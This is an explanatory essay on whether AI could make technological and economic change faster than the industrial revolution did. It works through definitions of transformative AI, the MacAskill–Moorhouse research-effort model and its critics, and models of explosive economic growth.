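# AI and the industrial revolution: how fast could technological change become?

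## What is claimed when AI is compared with the industrial revolution

The industrial revolution was Britain's shift to mechanised, fossil-fuelled production, and the spread of that shift abroad. Historians usually date the British part from about 1760 to 1840 or later. In those decades spinning and weaving moved from cottages into factories, coal gradually replaced wood, water and muscle, and the steam engine went from pumping out mines to driving mills and then trains. Earlier societies also had bursts of prosperity, which economic historians call efflorescences, but these faded, while the growth that began in Britain has continued to the present.

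That persistence is the main reason people use the industrial revolution as the yardstick for large change. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and found that the change after the industrial revolution was much larger than anything that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, plotted world output and war-making capacity over about four thousand years, and both curves turn sharply upward in the same period. The only change that writers on the subject rank beside it is the agricultural revolution, the move from hunting and gathering to settled farming, most of which happened before anyone kept records. The industrial revolution is therefore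 almost the only precedent with data for someone who thinks AI may change nearly everything.

### Some terms from the study of growth

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of combined labour, capital and other inputs. Take a mill where ten workers at ten looms weave 1,000 metres of cloth a week. If the owner rearranges the floor and the same workers and looms then weave 1,100 metres, TFP has risen by 10%. If the owner gets to 1,100 metres by adding an eleventh worker and an eleventh loom, TFP has not moved. For a whole economy, economists use growth accounting, which splits output growth into the parts due to more labour, more capital and higher TFP:

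growth of output = *a* × growth of capital + (1 − *a*) × growth of labour + growth of TFP

Here *a* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If *a* is 0.4, and output grows by 2.5% a year, capital by 3% and labour by 0.5%, then capital accounts for 1.2 percentage points of output growth, labour for 0.3, and TFP growth for the remaining 1.0. Economists don't observe TFP growth directly. They calculate it as this remainder, which also includes measurement errors, but it is still their usual proxy for technological progress.

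A general-purpose technology, such as steam or electricity, has many uses across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Its economic effect is large because so many industries use it. A machine that halves costs in an industry making up 2% of the economy saves about 1% of total output. A technology that cuts costs by only a tenth, but in industries making up 60% of the economy, saves about 6%, and could save more as it improves. Some inventions have enormous consequences without being general-purpose technologies. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of nuclear weapons, which permanently changed war and diplomacy but have hardly any other use.

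Growth is exponential when its rate is constant. An economy that grows by 1% a year doubles about every 70 years, however large it gets. Growth is hyperbolic when the rate rises as the quantity grows. In the simplest case the rate is proportional to size, so an economy that grows by 1% a year at size 1 grows by 2% at size 2 and 4% at size 4. (In symbols, d*Y*/d*t* = 0.01*Y*², where the exponential economy has d*Y*/d*t* = 0.01*Y*.) The hyperbolic economy takes 50 years to double, then 25, then 12.5. After those 87.5 years it is eight times its original size, while the exponential economy has grown by a factor of 2.4. The doublings keep getting shorter, and the equation gives infinite output in year 100. No real economy can reach that, so a hyperbolic curve can describe only a limited period of history.

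### Magnitude, speed and acceleration

People who compare AI with the industrial revolution may be making a claim about magnitude, speed or acceleration. The claim about magnitude is that AI's total effect will be as large or larger. The claim about speed is that the effect will arrive sooner, in years or a few decades rather than most of a century. The claim about acceleration is that the growth rate will rise to a new level and stay there, as it did after 1800. People often conflate these claims, but one can be true when another is false.

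A tenfold rise in income per person takes growth of 2.3% a year over a century, or 26% a year over a decade. The magnitude is the same but the speed differs. After the decade of 26% growth, the rate could fall back to its old level, leaving a much richer world that changes no faster than before. The acceleration would be lasting only if growth stayed at 26%. A lasting acceleration can also start modestly. If an economy's growth rises permanently from 2% to 4%, the economy will be 21% larger after ten years than it would have been otherwise, and about seven times as large after a hundred. During the first decade, the change would be hard to tell from a long boom.

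People often confuse the date when powerful AI arrives with the speed of the change that follows. A forecast that some very capable system will exist by 2030 is compatible with a transformation that then takes eighty years.

### Karnofsky's definition, and an attempt to grade it

The comparison entered discussions of AI largely through Holden Karnofsky's definition of "transformative AI". In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he explained why his organisation, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), planned to fund work in the field. He asked what the most significant developments in history had been, and whether anything in a given cause could match them. He thought AI might produce such a development, unlike most causes, and coined the term for systems that bring about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than)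 the agricultural or industrial revolution".

Since "comparable" leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways. It can do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing another technology that then drives such a transition. It can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of all wages. Or it can itself be the main driver, for instance as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons. Karnofsky admits that the rough and detailed definitions don't strictly imply each other. The jobs condition is about what AI is able to do, so AI could meet it before output statistics changed.

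Both versions are about the size of the change. Neither sets a time limit for the transition, and Karnofsky mentions speed only as a possibility, writing that broadly capable systems might transform the economy "possibly quickly". His probability of at least 10% within twenty years was for the development of transformative AI, not for the transition that would follow. Muehlhauser later wrote an Open Philanthropy page to clear up misreadings, and he makes this distinction explicit in a footnote. He writes that by 1810 the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been practically guaranteed, though most of it had yet to happen, and that AI could similarly "lock in" a vast change within a few decades but deliver it much later.

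Muehlhauser most wanted to correct a misreading about the size of the change being claimed. People heard "industrial revolution" and thought of the "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase from business conferences that puts AI in a series with electrification and computing. On his charts, the so-called second and third industrial revolutions are far smaller than the first. Someone thinking only of the fourth can therefore agree that AI will be "like the industrial revolution" and mean a much milder change than Karnofsky did.

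Karnofsky's one supporting argument from history is that two such transitions have occurred in the last 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, so nobody should dismiss a third as unprecedented. The argument is fair but modest, because two cases are enough to rule out the claim that a third is impossible but too few to estimate its probability.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone set out to make the word "transformative" less elastic. They collected four definitions then in use and found all of them ambiguous; one spoke of "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without any indication of what counts as radical. Their own proposal starts from what they call practically irreversible change, a change that no motivated group could undo even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Electricity qualifies, since removing it now would probably kill a great many people. From there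 they grade by breadth (how many parts of life the change touches) and by extremity (how large it is for its time), which gives a ladder:

| Level | What the AI could bring about | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Irreversible change across most important aspects of life, probably with a broad rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
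| Radically transformative | All of that, and extreme enough to shift the measures of human progress and well-being radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

The ladder is useful mostly for separating its top two rungs, the claim that AI is the new electricity and the much stronger claim that it is a new industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also notice a problem with the analogy. No single invention clearly produced the industrial revolution, which came from a cluster of technologies together with social conditions, so AI and the industrial revolution are not obviously the same sort of thing. They answer that AI may be less a single technology than a method that yields a cluster of them, such as language processing and robotics. That seems reasonable, though it leaves out the social conditions.

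Like Karnofsky's definition, the ladder measures only magnitude. Its creators leave the time frame to further research, but they suggest that because AI builds on existing information technology, it could reach the level of electricity in much less time than electricity took. The change would then be fast but not unprecedented in magnitude. They add that entrepreneurs might then struggle to find new uses for displaced labour, as they did after earlier waves of automation, so a fast change could be hard to manage even if it stayed on the middle rung.

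### Two claims with a decade attached

Later statements added a date and a deadline. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the following years, opens with the prediction that the impact of superhuman AI "over the next decade" will exceed that of the industrial revolution. This is a claim about speed as well as size, and the speed it implies depends on when one thinks the industrial revolution ended. If AI changes more in ten years than Britain's industrialisation did between 1760 and 1840, the change is at least eight times as fast on average. If the comparison is with everything industrialisation has brought about since 1760, it is more than 26 times as fast. The scenario also describes a narrower acceleration, in which a fictional company's AI assistants make its algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026. That speeds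 up one branch of research, and it takes further argument to show that the whole economy would speed up too. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues call much of the scenario guesswork.

The best-known version of the comparison comes from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’* (Crouse, 2025) quotes a Guardian interview in which he expected a change ten times bigger "and maybe 10 times faster". At a summit in India in February 2026, he explained that "faster" meant the change would probably unfold in a decade rather than a century, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026). His essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes an American standards body for advanced AI, predicts "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". The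 essay came out on 14 July 2026 (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

Hassabis claims both magnitude and speed, and gives a number for each. None of these statements includes a growth rate for the years after that decade. His numbers have stayed the same while his expected arrival date for artificial general intelligence has changed. According to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he went within a single year from expecting it in three to five years to expecting it in two to three. He uses the term to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain.

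It is harder to tell what the figures of ten measure. In both the Indian speech and the essay, Hassabis compares AI to fire or electricity just before he equates it with ten industrial revolutions, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank electricity one level below even a single industrial revolution.

### Why ten times ten is not a hundred

Some listeners multiply the two tens, and Hassabis has done so too. In a conversation at Stanford (transcript in McDowell, 2026), he went through the formula and added "that's like a hundred X of the Industrial Revolution". He thought this was probably an underestimate.

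The product is not an amount of change. On his own figures the amount is ten, and it stays ten whether it takes a decade or a millennium. What comes to a hundred is the amount per year, since ten times the change in a tenth of the time makes a hundred times the average pace. (Even this depends on his gloss about the decade. A traveller who goes ten times as far at ten times the speed is on the road exactly as long as before.)

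Then there is the matter of what "ten times the industrial revolution" would be, before anybody multiplies it by anything. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that the industrial revolution doubled income per person. Ten times that could mean at least three things:

| Reading of "ten times" | Income afterwards, if it starts at 1 | Growth needed to get there in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the gain | 11 | 27% a year |
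| Ten times the multiple | 20 | 35% a year |
| Ten doublings in a row | 1,024 | 100% a year |

The results differ by a factor of almost a hundred. The Decoder's headline about "ten industrial revolutions compressed into a single decade" matches the bottom row, perhaps unintentionally, because ten revolutions one after another compound. Hassabis's words in the article fit any of the three rows. Income is also only one possible measure, and for life expectancy, ten times the industrial revolution's multiple would be absurd.

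The hundred has an exact meaning only in the bottom row, which compares one doubling in a century with one doubling a year, a hundredfold difference in the growth rate. But incomes doubling every year is far faster growth than even the economists most impressed by AI usually discuss, and Hassabis's statements don't commit him to it. It is fairer to read the tens as emphasis. Without them, he is still predicting a change bigger than the industrial revolution within about a decade, as Kokotajlo and colleagues do.

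Three views of the coming decades make the comparison specific enough to test. The first concerns speed. AI, on this view, will add so much research effort that ten years could bring as much technological progress as a century would at the recent rate. The second, called explosive growth, concerns acceleration. On this view, AI able to replace human workers, including researchers, could raise the growth of world output to 30% a year or more, about ten times the recent rate. The third view, contrary to both, is that AI is a general-purpose technology like steam or electricity, whose effects may eventually be very large but will take decades to arrive because firms and institutions need that long to reorganise around it.

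## The case for a century of technological progress in a decade

The fullest argument that AI could bring a century of technological progress in ten years is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought. They argue that new technology comes from research, and that the amount of research people do grows by only about 4% a year, while the amount AI systems could do grows many times faster. This hardly affects the total while AI's share is small. Once AI's share matches the human share, total research will grow at roughly the AI rate, and technology will advance much faster, even though each extra researcher adds less than the one before.

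The argument requires AI that can do a good researcher's work, and then large increases in the amount of that AI every year. It doesn't require unlimited intelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of progress in a decade is "more likely than not", assuming there is no agreement to slow AI development.

### How fast AI research effort grows

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by how many human researchers, working remotely, would be needed to make the same contribution. AI reaches parity when it adds as much to research as doubling the human workforce would.

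They base their growth rate on trends as of early 2025. Developers were using about 4.5 times as much computing power, or compute, each year to train their largest models. Better algorithms were also cutting the compute needed for a model of given quality by a factor of about 3 a year. Together, these trends raised "effective training compute" more than tenfold a year. This is the raw compute that would be needed to get the same results without the better algorithms. The compute available for inference, the running of finished models, was growing about 2.5-fold a year.

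Developers can use progress in training to make models better or to make them cheaper to run. As a baseline, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that all of it goes into making them cheaper. A company with ten times the effective training compute can then run ten times as many copies of a model of fixed ability on the same chips, or 25 times as many on 2.5 times the chips. Prices roughly support the factor of ten. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in late 2022. By early 2025, a model that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04, a 500-fold fall.

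Training gains translate into lower running costs less directly than this suggests. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse also apply a rule of thumb from research on efficient training that halving a model's running cost takes four times the effective training compute. By that rule, a tenfold training gain would cut running costs by a factor of only 3.2, and AI research effort would grow about eightfold a year.

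MacAskill and Moorhouse still regard 25 as a minimum. It leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, which the AI company Anthropic informally estimated at another factor of 3 a year. It also assumes that developers only add copies of a model, when fewer but smarter models may achieve more. As an example, they cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player alive, beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move with advice from four world-class players.

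They also write that AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort. This compares annual growth of 2,400% (25-fold) with 4%. Measured by doublings, the ratio is about 80, because AI effort doubles 4.6 times a year and human effort doubles about once every 18 years. Either way, AI would overtake human researchers abruptly. At 25-fold annual growth, it would go from doing 4% as much research as the world's roughly ten million researchers to matching them in one year, and would do the work of 250 million researchers a year after that.

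However, parity also depends on what the models can do. The factor of 25 refers only to the number of copies of a model whose ability stays the same, and even a billion copies of a model that can't do research would do none.

### The same trends in late 2026

The hardware estimates have held up well. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the growth of training compute at 5 times a year since 2020, slightly above MacAskill and Moorhouse's 4.5. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold that year.

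Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The growth in agent capacity may be the more relevant figure for estimating how many AI researchers the world could run.

Running costs have also kept falling. Epoch AI finds that the price of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, so a tenfold fall is near the bottom of the range. Falling prices somewhat overstate the gains in efficiency, because they partly reflect cheaper chips, whose performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023.

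One source of growth in training compute may soon run out. Since 2018, about a third of the increase has come from training models for longer, and Epoch AI expects developers to reach the longest run that makes economic sense, about nine months, around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training runs to grow another 10,000-fold before reaching limits on electrical power, probably within a decade.

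### What Bloom and colleagues measured

To estimate technological progress from research effort, one has to know how much progress a given amount of research yields. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested the assumption, common in growth theory, that a constant number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a constant rate.

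Bloom and colleagues calculated what they called research productivity for each decade since the 1930s by dividing the growth rate of American TFP by that decade's research effort. To measure effort, they took American spending on research and development, together with smaller items such as software, books and films, and divided it by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of such men the money could have hired, even if some of it went on laboratory equipment.

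Research effort in this sense rose 23-fold, or by 4.3% a year. If research productivity had been constant, TFP growth would also have risen 23-fold. Instead, TFP growth fell by a little under half, so research productivity dropped by a factor of 41. At that rate of decline, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

Bloom and colleagues looked at single products and firms to test whether research productivity was falling within fields, or whether the overall decline only reflected effort spreading over more fields. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and it fell in more than 85% of the firms they sampled. There were exceptions, including one of their two measures for cotton, but they found no general pattern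 of constant productivity.

Bloom and colleagues use "harder" in a narrow sense. They define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, and they concede that a more accurate title would be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a note on the paper, asks why exponential growth should be the benchmark. It suits MacAskill and Moorhouse's purpose because their century of progress is also an amount of exponential growth.

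### The calculation

An idea production function is an equation that gives the growth rate of technology from research effort and the level of technology already reached. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this one:

growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, measured by TFP, *S* is research effort, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The two exponents stand for two kinds of diminishing returns.

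The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, since many people doing research at the same time will sometimes make the same discovery or follow the same dead end. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, a value that Bloom and colleagues tried as a check on their results. With this value, having a hundred times as many researchers speeds progress up by a factor of only 100^0.75, or about 32.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so the further technology has advanced, the more effort the next 1% takes. Bloom and colleagues (2017) estimated β at 3.4 for the American economy, assuming that researchers never duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate of 3.1, which falls to 2.4 when λ is 0.75, because duplication then explains part of the decline in research productivity. With β at 2.4, each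 doubling of the technology level cuts the growth that a given research effort produces by a factor of 2^2.4, or about 5.3.

If research effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at a steady rate too, with the extra effort exactly offsetting the extra difficulty. At that point, λ times the growth rate of *S* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. If research effort grows by 4% a year, TFP grows by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Over a century, that multiplies TFP by about 3.5, so a century of progress in a decade requires the same increase in ten years.

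The pace therefore has to rise tenfold, from 1.25% to 12.5% a year. Because of duplication, this takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times the research effort, rather than ten times. That increase is enough to reach the new pace at first, but ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast. To maintain the pace, research effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which over ten years multiplies it by another 1.4^10, or about 29. Multiplying the two factors gives MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of roughly 620 times today's research effort.

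Assuming a sudden 21.5-fold jump in research effort simplifies the arithmetic. If effort grows smoothly instead, it has to end up higher, because less research gets done in the early years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effort would have to grow by around 100% a year, or about a thousandfold over the decade. Solving the equation in continuous time gives a somewhat higher rate of about 120% a year, or between two and three thousandfold over the decade.

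They then compare the requirement with what AI might supply in the ten years after parity, in two scenarios. The figures are multiples per year, except in the last row.

| | Early 2025 | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5 | No growth | 2 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Inference compute | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| AI research effort | At least 25 | 5 | 25 |
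| AI research effort, total rise over ten years | – | 10 million | 100 trillion |

In the conservative scenario, training runs have already hit the limits of the power supply by the time AI reaches parity, and the other trends have slowed. Research effort still grows ten-million-fold, thousands of times more than a century of progress requires. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, TFP would end the decade at about 50 times its starting level, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the old rate.

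Their figure is a little high. In continuous time, the equation gives a TFP level about 33 times the starting one, or 280 years of progress. (Advancing the equation a year at a time, and using each year's closing research effort for the whole year, gives close to 50.) The conclusion holds either way. The exponents already build in severe diminishing returns, which is why ten million times the effort yields only about three centuries of progress. Pointing out that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't rebut the calculation.

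### Which assumptions carry the result

The calculation assumes parity, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use the record of AI's abilities to argue that it will come. On a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4 did little better than guessing, and 18 months later the best models outscored experts. By early 2025, models could match specialists on machine-learning problems with a time limit of up to about four hours, and the length of task they could complete was doubling roughly every seven months. MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolated from this trend that models would complete month-long tasks within three to six years. They also expect effective training compute to grow by at least another factor of about a million before scaling runs into its limits. An increase of that size separates GPT-2, which could barely answer a basic question, from GPT-4.

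MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that tests are tidier than research, in which people have to choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and wait days for a result. They have also become more cautious about how soon AI might match the best human researchers. They originally thought this fairly likely "within the coming years", but later changed the text to "within the coming decade or two".

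The trends also have to continue after parity, whenever that is. In a summary of the paper, Forethought claims that even if improvements slowed to half their rate, AI could still overtake human researchers and then grow by another millionfold within a decade. The equation broadly supports this. Halving the number of doublings a year reduces annual growth from 25-fold to fivefold, which is the conservative scenario. A century of progress in a decade requires about a quarter of the early-2025 pace, or a little over one doubling a year.

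The conservative scenario assumes that a power shortage stops training runs from growing, but that inference compute still doubles every year for a decade. Both could be true, since companies can spread inference over many sites more easily than a single training run, but a more cautious scenario would not count on it. If inference compute also stopped growing, better algorithms alone would raise research effort about 10,000-fold, and the equation would give about 125 years of progress. That result depends entirely on algorithms improving 2.5-fold every year without any growth in compute.

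The last assumption is that AI labour can substitute for human researchers, so that it adds directly to *S*. This partly depends on chip owners continuing to use a steady share of their chips for research, when they could sell that capacity for other work. The larger difficulty is that Bloom and colleagues derived *S* from all research spending, including equipment, whereas AI multiplies only the thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical experiments would slow progress, and they allow for this by raising the required research effort to 10,000 times.

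The value of λ also comes from a period in which research effort took more than a decade to double. Bloom and colleagues warn that duplication could be worse when effort rises quickly, and give as their example a doubling within a single year. In the conservative scenario effort rises fivefold every year. On the other hand, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who attribute about half of the apparent duplication to a fall in the average ability of researchers as the profession expanded. Copies of an AI model would not get less able as their number grew. There is no direct evidence on how these considerations balance out, but one can ask how bad duplication would have to be. With β at 2.4 and effort rising fivefold a year, λ would have to fall to about 0.37 before the decade held less than a century of progress. A hundred times the researchers would then speed progress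 up by a factor of only 5.5. (MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention an equation in which progress rises only with the logarithm of effort, and under that one the case is no longer clear.)

### What a software feedback loop would add

Many forecasts of very fast AI progress depend on a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve the algorithms behind AI and the improved systems find further improvements, all without new chips. The case for a century of progress in a decade doesn't depend on this loop, because the conservative scenario doesn't include it.

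A loop of this kind can easily die out. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the first successful office photocopier, the Xerox 914 of 1959. It saved researchers time, including those at Xerox who were designing the next photocopier, but the effect on later photocopiers was negligible. The feedback from AI could be stronger and still fade. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the second, but the second improves the third by only a factor of 1.5, the burst of progress soon dies down. The loop keeps going only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance, many times over.

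Estimates from several kinds of software suggest that the return has generally been more than a doubling. On that basis, MacAskill and Moorhouse think the loop would have a roughly even chance of producing accelerating progress. The acceleration would have to level off at some point, but perhaps not soon. On some measures, language models use about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human does by adulthood, and they doubt that the human brain is close to the limit of efficiency.

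They estimate that the loop could add another millionfold gain in effective training compute within a decade, about the same as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. This is one reason research effort grows 100-trillion-fold in their aggressive scenario. But technological progress grows far more slowly than effort. The equation turns a ten-million-fold increase in effort into about 280 years of progress, and a 100-trillion-fold increase into about 660 years. The loop might matter more for timing, because it could bring parity sooner and would keep AI improving if the supply of chips or power stopped growing.

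### Fodor's objections and Moorhouse's reply

James Fodor, a researcher in cognitive science, published a detailed criticism of the argument a few months after it appeared, and Moorhouse answered him.

Fodor first objects that MacAskill and Moorhouse compare unlike things. They credit AI researchers with every gain in compute and efficiency, but human researchers also get faster computers and better software each year, and the 4% figure doesn't reflect this. This is a fair criticism of the claim that AI effort grows hundreds of times faster. Bloom and colleagues' measure includes what laboratories spend on computers, but not the improvement in what a dollar's worth of computer can do.

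It affects the calculation less, because the value of β comes from the same historical record, in which researchers had those improving tools. Suppose that human research effort, counting better tools, grew by 10% a year. TFP growth was still only 1.25%, so ideas must have been getting harder to find even faster than Bloom and colleagues thought, and β would have to be 6. A tenfold pace for ten years would then need about 22,000 times the research effort, and the conservative scenario would yield just over 120 years of progress, which is still more than a century but by a much smaller margin. If inference compute also stopped growing, the equation would give only about 60 years.

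Fodor also doubts that the trends can continue. Most new technologies improve quickly at first and then slow down, as the fall in the cost of reading a genome did. The trends also depend on one another, because investors will spend less on chips if algorithms stop improving. This second point is stronger, because it means the inputs could all slow at once, which makes the break-even pace of a quarter seem more likely. Moorhouse agrees that nobody can take the trends for granted. But he argues that they have already lasted through many tenfold increases, so someone who knew nothing else should expect them to last through several more.

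Fodor pointed to two disappointing releases of early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4, as signs that a slowdown might have begun. Moorhouse also called GPT-4.5 disappointing, and thought short timelines less likely than he had six months or a year before. Later evidence points against a slowdown. The top score on Epoch AI's index of AI capability, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason step by step came out. Models without that training improved by 6 points a year. Moorhouse had suggested in his reply that new gains might come from a different source, such as letting models compute for longer before they answer.

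Fodor objected that the evidence for the software feedback loop comes from a paper on four narrow fields, including computer vision and programs for solving logic problems, and that the paper stresses the weakness of its estimates. Moorhouse answered that returns needn't diminish faster in a broad field. A program that only plays checkers may run out of possible improvements sooner than one that does many things. But he put the probability of the loop at perhaps 40%.

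The most important disagreement is about parity. Fodor is surprised that so much of the argument rests on scores on science questions and coding problems, when nobody has shown that these scores predict how well a model would do research. Models may have seen similar questions in training, they often fail on altered versions of a task, and developers have a strong incentive to report good results. He also says he knows of no case in which language models have greatly accelerated any part of science.

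That last remark is now out of date. According to Epoch AI, a quarter of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. But contributing substantially to some papers in one subject that needs no laboratory is still far less than doing as much research as all human researchers together. Fodor's main point, that test scores don't establish parity, still stands.

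Moorhouse largely accepted it. He thinks the best models are broad, meaning they would do well on most mental tasks on a list written by someone who had never seen them perform. But he agreed that high scores often don't translate into usefulness. In his example, if AI does a fifth of a researcher's work a thousand times faster, the researcher gets only about 25% faster overall, because the other four-fifths takes as long as before.

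He also restated his and MacAskill's main claim, that continued AI progress could greatly speed up technology and growth after parity, if parity ever comes. He called this plausible, "though not overwhelmingly likely", which is noticeably weaker than the paper's conclusion that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. He said they weren't predicting parity by 2030, and he considers it unlikely that technology will be advancing ten times as fast across the board by then.

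## The case for a jump in economic growth

Economic growth comes from better technology, more capital or more labour. The argument that AI could make output grow about ten times as fast starts from a difference between capital and labour. An economy can invest part of this year's output in machines and have more machines next year. Investment can also train and equip workers, but it hardly adds to their number.

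A limited supply of workers holds growth back, because extra machines add little without people to run them. If labour accounts for 70% of production and capital for 30%, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 23%, whereas doubling both doubles output. If AI could do any job, an economy could double both its labour and its machines through investment alone, by building more chips and robots along with other equipment.

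Economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, argues that labour was accumulable until about 1880, because higher output led to larger populations, and that AI could restore this feedback. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu 2023) calculates how strong the feedback would have to be to produce explosive growth.

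### When growth accelerates

Their first model describes an economy in which AI can do all the work, so that "capital" includes the chips and robots that replace workers:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^β

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(−φ) × *I*^λ

*Y* is output, *A* is TFP, *K* is capital and *I* is the output invested in research. The exponents λ and φ correspond to λ and β in MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, but β here measures how much output rises with capital. Doubling capital doubles output if β is 1 and raises output by 60% if β is 0.68.

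The ratio λ/φ gives the long-run return to research. Doubling research investment eventually multiplies TFP by 2^(λ/φ). Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, based on Bloom and colleagues' measurements, so a doubling eventually raises TFP by about 25%.

Now suppose that capital and research investment both double. Output rises by a factor of 2^(β + 0.32). If β is 1, that is a factor of 2.5, so the economy can more than double its investment in the next round, and growth speeds up. If β is 0.6, output rises by a factor of only 1.9, and growth slows down. The growth rate stays constant if output exactly doubles, so growth is hyperbolic if λ/φ + β > 1, which here means β above 0.68.

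Erdil and Besiroglu think β could well be close to 1, because a company that copies a factory and its AI staff should get twice the output. Shortages of land or energy could make β lower. When human labour is necessary and in fixed supply, the exponent on capital is only about 0.3, which explains why today's economy doesn't accelerate. The 0.32 estimate already includes the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found.

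However, the condition determines only whether growth accelerates, and the acceleration could be slow. Erdil and Besiroglu write the result as d*Y*/d*t* ∝ *Y*^*c*, where *c* is λ/φ + β. With *c* at 1.32, an economy that started at 3% growth would take over 90 years to reach 30%, and by then it would be more than a thousand times larger. For explosive growth this century, the growth rate would probably have to jump soon after AI workers arrived.

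### The price of an AI worker

Their second model is about such a jump. It leaves out technological progress altogether:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3

*A* is now constant, and *L* is the number of workers, human or AI. Each year the economy saves a share *s* of its output. It spends some of this on AI workers, at a cost of *c̄* dollars for each one that can replace an average American worker, and the rest on ordinary capital. Using figures for the American economy, Erdil and Besiroglu find that output eventually grows by more than 30% a year if

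*c̄* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

To estimate *c̄*, they start from the human brain. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess is that matching the brain takes 10^15 calculations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. At 2023 prices, a dollar bought about 2 × 10^18 calculations on AI hardware, so an AI worker would cost about $15,000. That is a tenth of $150,000, and *s*^(10/7) is 0.1 when *s* is about 20%. Western countries have often saved that much, and several East Asian countries have saved far more.

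The answer depends heavily on the price. Rearranging the inequality gives a growth rate of 30% × *s* × (150,000/*c̄*)^0.7, which produces these results:

| Cost of an AI worker | Growth if the economy saves 20% | Saving rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| $7,500 | 49% | 12% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 20% |
| $30,000 | 19% | 32% |
| $60,000 | 11% | 53% |
| $150,000 | 6% | 100% |

The bottom row is a realistic possibility. Carlsmith's higher estimate for the brain is 10^16 calculations a second, which makes an AI worker ten times as expensive, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth then looks unlikely at current prices. But they estimate that the cost of computing halves about every two and a half years, so it would fall tenfold in a little over eight years. AI could also be more efficient than the brain, and a company can copy its best AI worker as many times as it likes.

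Other omissions make the estimate look too low. The $15,000 covers computing but not a robot body, and industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding have cost around $100,000. A rush to buy chips could also push up their price.

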